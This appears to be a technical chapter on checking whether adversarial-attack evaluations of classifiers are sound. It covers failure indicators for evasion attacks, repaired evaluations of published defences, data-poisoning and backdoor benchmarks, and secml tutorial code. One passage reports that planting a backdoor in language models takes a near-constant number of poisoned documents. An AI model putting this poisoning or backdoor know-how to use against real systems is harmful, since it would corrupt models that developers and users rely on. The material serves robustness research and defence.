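With k set to 10, the limit is 1%. If the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during the attack and the last ten steps account for 0.06 of that drop, D is 0.06 / 1.5 = 4%, which is over the limit, so the attack had not finished. An attack with only ten steps always has a D of 100% if it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole attack.

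Pintor and colleagues set both limits low because they consider missing a flawed evaluation worse than questioning a sound one. They chose the limits using the same nine models on which they then demonstrated the method. This reuse matters little for unstable predictions, since any limit from 10% to 30% would have given the same warnings. The two defences with noisy gradients averaged 41% and 100%, while no other model exceeded about 3%. The gap for incomplete optimisation is narrower in absolute terms, with an average of 0.3% for an ordinary network and 6.9% for the least obvious unfinished attack.

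### Returning the last point instead of the best

An attack can find an adversarial example and then lose it. Suppose the attack loss is negative when the classifier is wrong, and PGD produces these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The classifier is wrong at the point reached in step 2, but step 3 moves out of the misclassified region. If the program returns the point from step 4, the evaluator will count this input as robust.

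Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. AutoAttack has a related weakness. It returns the original input when it finds no adversarial example, so an evaluator who planned to try the altered inputs on a second model would be testing that model on unaltered ones.

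The error had a large effect on the evaluation of one published defence, k-winners-take-all. On 23 of 100 images, the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it. Keeping those examples would have lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% without any improvement to the search.

Software can correct this error automatically by recording every point the attack tries and keeping the best one, whatever the attack returns. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, does this. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should test the saved point again, because it may have succeeded only by chance.

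### The order of checks and repairs

The checks follow a fixed order because some failures make later results meaningless:

1. Choose the attack, its settings and the inputs.
2. On ten randomly chosen inputs, check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. If either occurs on even one input, repair it before going on.
3. Run the attack on all the inputs.
4. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. Make the repairs and rerun the attack on the affected inputs.
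5. If these checks find nothing but the attack still fails, run it without a perturbation budget on ten inputs. If it fails on any of them, change the loss.

A convergence check, for example, gives little information about an attack that has been following noise. So when Pintor and colleagues set the limit, they ignored the convergence figures for the two defences with unstable predictions.

Testing only ten inputs saves computation but can miss a rare problem. If an unbounded attack would fail on 5% of all inputs, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of including none of those 5%.

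The protocol is only partly automatic. A program can return the best point or double the number of steps, but a person who understands the defence has to adapt the attack or find a better loss.

### Seven repaired evaluations

Pintor and colleagues applied the protocol to seven defences. They picked six because other researchers had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong. The seventh, deep neural rejection, came partly from their own group, and nobody had broken it before. For each defence they reproduced the original attack on 100 inputs, ran APGD with two losses, and then repaired the original attack. The last four columns give robust accuracy in per cent:

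| Defence | Main warnings about the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
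| TWS detector | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Some of the repairs were simple. The ensemble's developers had run PGD for only 10 steps, and running it for 100 reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%. For defensive distillation, attacking the logits instead of the probabilities was enough.

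The TWS ("Turning a Weakness into a Strength") detector identifies adversarial examples by measuring how much the classifier's decision changes around an input. Its developers wrote their own PGD, which multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. If a gradient entry is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, the pixel moves by only 0.00001 per step. After 50 such steps, it has moved less than 2% of the allowed 0.031. Using the sign of the gradient and running 100 steps fixed the attack.

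JPEG compression, used as a defence, compresses each image before the network classifies it. The original attack targeted the network without this step. It also minimised the change needed to cross the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance from the compression could reverse the misclassification. The repaired attack used BPDA to account for the compression and was optimised for high-confidence misclassification.

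Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs. The original attack sometimes got stuck in this class, so the repair included a loss that avoids it. The DLR loss can also fail against this defence because it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Far from the training data, the model gives all classes nearly the same score, so this gap is close to zero and the loss stops being useful.

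Pintor and colleagues tested two of the defences in modified form. They used only one of the several detectors that make up TWS, and they combined JPEG compression with a layer from another defence, which makes the gradients misleading.

The protocol did clearly better than an automatic attack on three of the seven defences: k-winners-take-all, input transformations and JPEG compression. In these cases, the attack had to average over noise or get around a step without a usable gradient. For the other four, the better of the two APGD runs did about as well as the repaired attack. Two indicators raised warnings about k-winners-take-all even after the repair, so the 9% figure for that defence was probably too high.

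Pintor and colleagues also examined two evaluations they considered sound, each using 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 0% for an ordinary network and 48% for an adversarially trained one, and no indicator raised a warning for either.

The indicators also work outside image classification. An attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, left it with 26% robust accuracy. The indicators detected unusable gradients and showed that the attack had found adversarial examples for 12% of the files but discarded them. Pintor and colleagues suggest repairs for both problems but do not report a new robust accuracy. They found no failures in attacks on a linear detector of Android malware and on a network that recognises spoken words.

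These tests show that the indicators can detect known mistakes. They included too few sound evaluations to show how often the indicators would wrongly flag one.

### Were six recent evaluations unreliable?

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six networks from recent papers, five of them from RobustBench. For every network, the attack failed on at least two of ten inputs even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. No other indicator raised a warning. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

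An unbounded attack should always succeed, so each failure means that the search missed an adversarial example. That example may lie far outside the budget of 8/255, so the failure doesn't show that the attack missed one within the budget, or that the reported robust accuracy is too high.

The loss may not be the cause of the failure either. The original attack on the ensemble took 10 steps of 0.003, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.030, just under its budget of 0.031. Removing the budget gave it no extra room, and it failed on three of ten inputs because it was too short. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, PGD would still jump over the adversarial region without a budget. The best loss stops improving, so the convergence check passes. The unbounded test detects the failure, but the remedy is a smaller step, not a new loss.

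Later attacks provide a better test of the claim. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced an attack that learns which starting directions work against a given model and gradually gives up on the hardest images. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for every CIFAR-10 model tested, including five of the six questioned networks:

| Training method | Unbounded failures out of 10, cross-entropy and DLR | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
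|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 4 and 3 | 59.53% | 59.42% |
| HYDRA | 4 and 4 | 57.14% | 57.06% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 4 and 3 | 60.04% | 59.98% |
| MMA training | 2 and 2 | 41.51% | 41.27% |
| Data augmentation | 4 and 5 | 64.25% | 64.19% |

The data-augmentation paper published several networks. The new attack was tried on two of them, and the row shows the larger one. The smaller one lost 0.09 points. RobustBench lists no lower figures for any of the five.

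For four of these networks, a stronger attack found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. The warning is more justified for MMA training, where plain PGD gave 47.78%, about 6.5 points above the best later result, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have considerably overestimated the network's robustness. Yet this network had the fewest unbounded failures of the six, so the number of failures did not indicate the size of the error, although ten inputs are too few for a precise comparison.

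The sixth network was trained with the method in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), which makes a network less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that it can refuse altered images. APGD left the network with 90% accuracy, about the same as the method's clean accuracy of 89.9%, so the attack had found almost no adversarial examples. It also failed on all ten inputs when run with no limit on the size of the change.

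The indicator gave the correct result for this evaluation. Stutz and colleagues' own paper already included a far more effective attack, which maximises the confidence of a wrong answer and accepts a step only if it helps. At a budget of 0.03, this attack reduced accuracy to 5% when the network could not refuse inputs. With refusal allowed, the error rate under the worst of all their attacks was still 68.4%.

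The attack's success on this kind of network depends heavily on its settings. On photographs of house numbers, with refusal allowed, the error rate was only 5% with 200 iterations but 22.8% with 1,000. Starting from a random point instead of the original image lowered it to 5.2%, even with 2,000 iterations. Cinà and colleagues later ran APGD on a network of this type with a search over budgets, and it eventually succeeded on every image under both l1 and l2. APGD's unbounded failures therefore came from how the attack was run.

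### When no indicator raises a warning

Pintor and colleagues state that a stronger attack may still lower the robust accuracy even if no indicator detects a failure. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none.

An attack can pass every check and still miss an adversarial example. Suppose only one pixel matters, and the classifier is wrong if the pixel becomes at least 0.02 darker or at least 0.2 brighter. At the original value, the loss falls as the pixel gets brighter. With a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.005, PGD brightens the pixel, reaches the limit after seven steps and stays there. The gradient is smooth, the best loss has stopped falling, and the path contains no adversarial example. Without a budget, PGD continues to 0.2 and succeeds. No indicator therefore raises a warning, even though darkening the pixel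 by 0.02 would have fooled the classifier within the budget.

Errors of a few percentage points are also easy to miss. *Adaptive Auto Attack* tested what appears to be the same adversarially trained network that Pintor and colleagues used as a sound example. On the full test set, the network's robust accuracy was 52.19% under the paper's version of PGD and 49.16% under its strongest attack. Pintor and colleagues measured 48%, but they used only 100 images, so their margin of error was about 10 points, too large to detect a 3-point difference.

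Another kind of check tests whether an attack can find an adversarial example that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) does this by modifying the defended network so that any correct attack must be able to break it. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed. The test catches weak attacks that leave no obvious trace in their loss curves. Passing it does not prove that an attack is strong enough, because the planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than the natural ones.

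Talluri reports that an automatic screening step in AUTO-ART correctly identified gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure measures how often a warning is right, not how many masked models the screening misses.

### Can attack paths measure robustness?

The indicators use an attack's path to judge the attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path can also be used to judge the model. The study trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey images of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The robust accuracies, measured with 20 steps of PGD and three random starts, were:

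| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded every step of a single PGD run on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Since their robust accuracies at 0.2 differ by nearly 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves are not a reliable guide to a model's robustness.

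The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because it compares loss curves from attacks with a budget of 0.1 to robust accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks have almost the same robust accuracy, so one would expect similar loss curves. A fair test would use loss curves recorded at 0.2.

The results for gradient direction are more informative. Durgule measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained with the smaller budget and 0.20 for the other. Their robust accuracies at this attack budget differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so networks with very similar robustness can differ greatly in how steady their gradient directions are.

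The number of steps before the first error, which Durgule considers the clearest sign of robustness, largely restates robust accuracy, since the images that survive all 20 steps are roughly those the attack fails on. Durgule also describes scattered failures for one of the two adversarially trained networks and a high survival rate for the other. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the accuracies, since dividing robust by clean accuracy at 0.1 suggests that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive.

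The study used one small architecture and one dataset, and its results don't justify replacing robust accuracy with a measurement taken from the attack's path. When the loss falls steadily and then levels off, PGD may have found the worst change within the budget, or it may have stopped at a weaker one, as in the one-pixel example.

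## Testing attacks on the training data

The evaluations described so far test attacks on a classifier that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes the training data instead, so she has to work out how her changes will affect the trained classifier.

Suppose a detector computes the mean of its training points and accepts any new point within a distance of 1 from it. Its 100 clean training points have a mean of 0, so it accepts points between −1 and 1 and rejects one at 1.15. An attacker then adds 25 training points at 1. The mean moves to 25 / 125 = 0.2, so the detector now accepts points between −0.8 and 1.2, including the one at 1.15.

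The attacker controls 20% of the training data here, though 18 points would have been enough. She places them at 1, where the old detector accepts them, because its owner may discard rejected points before retraining. If the owner keeps everything, a single point at 15.2 moves the mean far enough. An evaluator must therefore state how many points the attacker controls and how the owner checks the data.

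### A problem with two levels

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem that contains a second one:

choose P to maximise L(V, w*), where w* minimises the training loss on D and P together

D is the clean training data, P contains the attacker's points, and w* denotes the learned weights. L is again the ordinary classification loss, and V is a separate set of clean validation data. The attacker chooses P but can influence the weights only through the learner.

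In the detector example, w* is the mean, so a formula gives the learner's response, but a neural network has no such formula. An evasion attack on a network needs one forward and one backward pass per step, because the weights stay the same. Moving a training point changes the weights, so the attacker has to retrain the network to see the effect of each move.

Computing the exact gradient is also slow, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, the matrix has 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Attacks on deep networks therefore rely on approximations, and when an attack fails, the approximation may be the reason. Testing the computed poison points then takes a full training run, or several if training is random.

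### Overall accuracy, chosen inputs and backdoors

Poisoning attacks have three main aims, which need different measurements:

| Attack | Aim | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Make the classifier wrong on as many ordinary inputs as possible | Error on clean test data |
| Targeted | Make it wrong on one or a few chosen inputs | Share of chosen inputs that get the attacker's class |
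| Backdoor | Make it wrong on any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's class |

Only the backdoor attacker also alters inputs at test time. Targeted and backdoor attackers try to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, so a normal accuracy test won't reveal their attacks. For example, a poisoned classifier of street signs may recognise almost every stop sign but classify one with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign.

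Attackers also differ in their control over labels. A label-flip attack changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the training images slightly and keeps their correct labels, so that a person checking the data sees nothing wrong.

### Poisoned network traffic

The third example in the framework paper by Biggio, Fumera and Roli is a detector that learns what normal web traffic looks like and raises an alarm for anything else. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector regularly retrains on traffic collected while it is running, which can include packets sent by an attacker.

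The attacker wants her later intrusions to look normal. She sends packets with the same byte counts as those intrusions but with the bytes shuffled, so they do no harm and pass a filter for known intrusions. She knows the features and the general type of classifier, but not its parameters or the rest of its training data.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal examples only, on 20,000 legitimate packets. They added attack packets to the training data until these made up half of it, and tested the classifier on 20,000 packets from the next day and 205 real intrusions. They compared two values of the setting γ. A larger γ shrinks the region that each training packet influences.

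Without an attack, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it did worse once attack packets made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%. The larger value makes the model form a narrow peak around every training packet, including the attacker's, so intrusions that match the attacker's packets also look normal.

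A designer who compared performance only on clean data would have chosen the fragile setting. The 30% figure is less certain than the ranking at small shares, because this attack copies the intrusions without solving the two-level problem. An optimised attack might damage the sturdier detector at a smaller share.

### One mislabelled digit

A support vector machine trained on 100 images is small enough to retrain after every change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used this to attack the two-level problem directly, for an attacker who knows all the training data and can add an image with any label:

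1. Copy an image from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Add it to the training data and update the classifier.
3. Compute how changing each of its pixels would affect the loss on 500 validation images.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises this loss, keeping its pixels within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) tested an attack on the training data using three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Adding a single crafted image, about 1% of the training data, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

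These were the best results from five starting images. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many runs without such restarts, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error, and the results varied widely. The best of five is a fair measure of what an attacker can achieve by rehearsing on the real training data, but the average is a better guide to a single attempt. Neither result applies directly to large datasets, where a single image has much less influence.

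The attack also assumes that the attacker chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues point out that a spammer can send any message, but the filter's users decide whether to mark it as spam.

### Comparison with random errors

The attack starts with an ordinary mislabelled image, so the error after the first update measures the damage from a random label flip. The optimised image did considerably more damage. Without this comparison, an evaluator may credit an attack with damage that careless labelling would also have caused. For example, if poisoning 5% of the data raises the error from 3% to 8%, but flipping the same number of labels at random raises it to 7%, the optimisation has added only one percentage point.

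Testing with random label flips gives a baseline but little information about the worst case. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random flips can do far less harm than the attacker's best choice of flips, which is computationally intractable to find exactly. In the detector example, adding 25 points drawn at random from around 0 would leave the mean almost unchanged.

### Four attacks under common conditions

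In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues examined how far published success rates depend on the way the attacks were tested. They concentrated on four attacks on image classifiers:

- **Feature collision** alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the target image.
- **Convex polytope** surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images.
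- The **clean-label backdoor** makes training images harder to classify and adds a patch to them, which the network then learns to rely on.
- The **hidden-trigger backdoor** alters images so that their representations resemble those of images with the patch, without showing the patch itself.

Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated a test from each original paper on CIFAR-10, then changed one part of it at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, each from about 100 trials:

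| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Usual optimiser, with random crops and flips of training images | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18, a widely used network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
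| Network type unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The original convex polytope test already used ResNet-18 and the original clean-label backdoor test used an unfamiliar network, so those entries repeat the first row. For convex polytope in the second row, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of the 12% in its appendix. With either figure, the crops and flips developers routinely apply were enough to stop most of these attacks.

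The limit on pixel changes matters because some "clean-label" images were visibly altered. Feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, and a person checking the data would probably have removed it.

The last row tests whether the attacker needs the exact target image. Cinà and colleagues criticise attacks that researchers optimise and test on the same image, because an attacker who wants a camera to misread a stop sign can't know in advance what image the camera will record. This objection does not apply to the intrusion-detection example, because the attacker sends the intrusions herself.

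The low success rates in the table don't prove that networks resist poisoning under these conditions, because Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly changed the victim without adapting the attack to it. In a further experiment, the attacker controlled 250 of 2,500 training images and faced unfamiliar networks. Feature collision succeeded 17% of the time when she prepared her images on one network and 69% when she used several. The gain may depend on how closely those networks resemble the victim's, but it shows that the 17% rate understated what she could do.

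### Pretrained features

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained, keep its feature extractor, and train only a new final layer. Feature collision suits this case because the extractor stays fixed, so a poisoned image whose representation matches the target's before training still matches it afterwards. If the developer trains the whole network, the two representations move apart.

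In the original feature collision test, the network had also been pretrained on the data that the attacker later poisoned. She was in effect changing the training set for the last few passes only. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that pretrains on one dataset and poisons another. It also tests networks trained from scratch, and limits pixel changes to 8/255. The attacker controls 1% of the training images. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

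| Attack | Fixed features, known to attacker | Fixed features, unknown to attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Bullseye polytope, a later version of convex polytope, did very well with known features but almost never worked on a network trained from scratch. Witches' Brew, which was designed for training from scratch, alters images so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. It succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network the attacker had used for preparation, and 25% and 8% of the time on two other types, for an average of 26%.

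### Share of the data and number of points

Some attacks require control of an implausibly large share of the training data. Cinà and colleagues mention two indiscriminate attacks on deep networks that alter nearly the whole training set, and find their success unsurprising. In 2022 they considered it an open question whether an attacker who controls a realistic share of the data could seriously lower a deep network's overall accuracy.

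To estimate what share of the training data an attacker might realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and looked at the first 100 results for each. Depending on the class, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100 images. An attacker who controls 10% of one class controls only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes.

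A percentage alone is also a poor description of an attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the size of the dataset, with these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | 5 of 500 images | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 53 |

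The convex polytope attack appears to be the best attack on the smallest dataset and the worst on the largest. Two papers may therefore report opposite rankings if their datasets differ in size, even when 1% of the data is poisoned in both.

Later work on language models strengthens the case against measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share an attacker needed shrank as the dataset grew.

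This doesn't hold for every attack. In the detector example, the shift in the mean depends only on the share of attack points, so 25 points among 10,000 clean ones would move it by 0.0025. An evaluator should report both the number of attack points and the size of the dataset.

### Training seeds and small samples

Training usually starts from random weights, and the same poisoned data may work with one set of starting weights and fail with another. If an attack on a given target works for half of all random seeds, an evaluator who uses one fixed seed will record either complete success or complete failure. The original tests of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks reused the same pretrained networks for every trial.

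Those tests used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, and the hidden-trigger paper used only ten on CIFAR-10. At a success rate of 50%, ten trials leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 100 trials as a compromise, because each trial requires retraining a classifier.

They also recommend choosing the classes at random, because the original papers mostly used a single pair, such as frogs and aeroplanes. They say that success rates change "dramatically" with the pair, but their comparison shows more modest differences. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random ones, while convex polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time.

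### Easy and hard targets

Even with enough trials, an average can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method behind Witches' Brew on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes. They tried to make the classifier label each picture as each of the nine other classes, and ran every attack eight times, for 7,200 training runs in total. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs and 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their runs.

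The average is also much higher than the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same method, although both teams poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and attacked a ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200 and took all their targets from one class. Neither paper shows whether these differences explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues found that images which a network classifies correctly throughout clean training are harder targets for poisoning attacks. They want researchers to judge attacks by the hardest targets, and defenders to protect the easiest ones. The hard targets matter most if an attacker needs one particular image misclassified. If any of several images would do, she can pick an easy one, so a low success rate on hard targets is weak evidence of security.

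Xu and colleagues look for vulnerable images without retraining. They start from a clean network and compute the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for an image, then find the smallest single step along this gradient that changes the prediction. A small step suggests that the image is an easy target. They also calculate the minimum share of poisoned data needed to reach the resulting weights. An attacker with a smaller share might still succeed by reaching other weights that also misclassify the image.

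### Defences need their own attacks

Many defences remove unusual training points. In the detector example, a filter that discards every point more than 1 from the clean mean would keep all 25 of the attacker's points. Real attackers can adapt in similar ways. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack that places its poison points close together so that a search for outliers misses them.

Researchers had put few defences through such tests by 2022. The survey found about fifty defences that researchers had tested against backdoors with a simple patch, but only eleven tested against natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses. Researchers had tested only about a sixth of the defences against more than one kind of trigger. The adaptive backdoor attacks in the survey also tended to break the same few defences, so the rest remained largely untested. Cinà and colleagues suggest developing automatic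 indicators of failed poisoning attacks, like those Pintor and colleagues built for evasion.

Researchers have still not agreed on common tests. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, finds that studies use different datasets and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two attacks but leaves three cases to future work: attackers with partial knowledge, attackers with limited control over training, and defenders who check their data.

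## How secml and SecML-Torch run an evaluation

In a security evaluation, the evaluator computes gradients, runs several attacks, records what each one does at every step, and repeats all of this at a range of budgets. The free Python library secml (spelled SecML in its documentation) automates these repetitive tasks. The University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One released the code in August 2019 after more than five years of work. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) first described the library, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) updated the description for a journal. The Cagliari group also develops SecML-Torch, a separate library for neural networks.

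### Gradients through the whole system

secml can attack neural networks built with PyTorch and classifiers from scikit-learn, a widely used collection of standard learning methods. PyTorch computes gradients automatically. scikit-learn does not provide the gradients that attacks need, so secml's developers worked out the formulas and added them. An evaluator can then run the same attack on a support vector machine and on a deep network.

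The evaluator can also chain preprocessing steps to the classifier, and secml computes the gradient of the whole chain. For example, if a preprocessing step divides each feature by 10 before passing it to the two-feature linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, −1), the gradient with respect to the original features is (0.3, −0.1).

Leaving a preprocessing step out of the chain can accidentally change the threat model. Networks trained on ImageNet usually expect normalised images. For the red channel, normalisation subtracts 0.485 from each value and divides the result by 0.229. If an evaluator normalises the image first and then limits the attack to values between 0 and 1, the attack can only use red values between 0.485 and 0.714 in the original image. An l2 budget also shrinks to less than a quarter of its intended size. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*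 puts the normalisation inside the model so that the limits apply to the original pixels.

### Changing only the optimiser

secml divides an attack into an objective and an optimiser. The objective is the attack loss, together with the limits on the input. The optimiser is the procedure that searches for the lowest loss, such as PGD. It needs the value of the loss at each point it tries and, if it is gradient-based, the gradient there. Replacing the optimiser leaves the attacker's goal and budget as they were.

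Pintor and colleagues point out that a user can go from a white-box to a black-box attack by replacing a gradient-based optimiser with a gradient-free one. This can work because an attacker who sees only scores can use them to estimate the gradient. For the linear classifier, three queries are enough. The score is 0.2 at (0.4, 0.5), 0.23 at (0.41, 0.5) and 0.19 at (0.4, 0.51). Subtracting the first score from each of the other two and dividing by 0.01 gives (3, −1), the gradient that a white-box attacker would have computed directly.

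The split also helps diagnose problems. If a gradient-free search reaches a lower loss than PGD on the same objective, the evaluator can rule out a difference in goal or budget and look for a fault in the gradients or settings.

The released code offers less choice of optimiser than the paper suggests. SecML's documentation lists four: PGD, two PGD variants that adjust the step size, and a wrapper for the scientific library SciPy. None is a dedicated gradient-free method. The wrapper supports two SciPy methods (Biggio and Melis, *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_scipy*). Both follow gradients, although SciPy can estimate the gradients from the model's outputs, as in the example above.

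This is practical for two features but not for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, where a single estimate takes 150,529 queries. It also doesn't work well against a defence that rounds its inputs, because the tiny changes used for the estimate usually don't change the rounded values. For a practical black-box attack on images, a user has to write an optimiser or use an attack from another library.

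### What the wrappers record

secml can run attacks from CleverHans and Foolbox through wrappers, which add records that help to explain a failure. Where possible, they store the attack loss and every point the attack tried, and they count how often it evaluated the classifier and its gradient. A tutorial in SecML's documentation runs three Foolbox attacks on a point with two features, each between 0 and 1:

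| Attack | Classifier evaluations | Gradient evaluations | l2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong class | 101 | 100 | 0.20 (its full budget) |
| Carlini-Wagner (CW), one chosen class | 901 | 900 | 0.15 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, any wrong class | 17 | 0 | 0.52 |

CW, a minimum-norm attack, needed so many evaluations because it ran 100 steps for each of nine values of a setting that balances the size of the change against the loss. The noise attack needed very few, but its change was about three and a half times as large as CW's. An evaluator who relied on the noise attack alone would greatly overestimate how far this point is from a misclassification.

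Evaluators can also use the counts to check the settings quickly. If an evaluator sets 100 steps and the record shows ten gradient evaluations, the attack stopped early. Some convergence checks are impossible because the loss is not available for every wrapped attack.

### From data to curve

SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning* goes through a complete evaluation on artificial data: 1,100 points with two features, in three clusters that serve as classes. The code below is a condensed version without the import lines. It begins by splitting and scaling the data:

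```python
points = CDLRandomBlobs(
    n_samples=1100, n_features=2, cluster_std=0.8,
    centers=[[-2, 0], [2, -2], [2, 2]], random_state=999).load()
train, test = CTrainTestSplit(
    test_size=100, train_size=1000, random_state=999).split(points)
scaler = CNormalizerMinMax()
train.X = scaler.fit_transform(train.X)
test.X = scaler.transform(test.X)
```

The program computes the scale from the training points only, so that no information about the test points leaks into training. Because it scales the data before the attack, all budgets are in scaled units.

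The next step trains a support vector machine and measures its clean accuracy:

```python
model = CClassifierMulticlassOVA(CClassifierSVM, kernel=CKernelRBF())
model.set_params({'kernel.gamma': 100, 'C': 0.1})
model.fit(train.X, train.Y)
clean = CMetricAccuracy().performance_score(
    y_true=test.Y, y_pred=model.predict(test.X))
```

The tutorial uses cross-validation to choose the two settings. Clean accuracy is 99%, so the model misclassifies one of the 100 test points without any attack. An evaluator who skipped this measurement might count that point as a successful attack.

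The evaluator then tries the attack on one point:

```python
x0, y0 = test[5, :].X, test[5, :].Y
attack = CAttackEvasionPGDLS(
    classifier=model, distance='l2', dmax=0.4, lb=0, ub=1,
    y_target=None, double_init=False,
    solver_params={'max_iter': 100, 'eta': 0.3,
                   'eta_min': 0.1, 'eps': 1e-4})
labels, scores, altered, loss = attack.run(x0, y0)
print(attack.f_eval, attack.grad_eval)
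```

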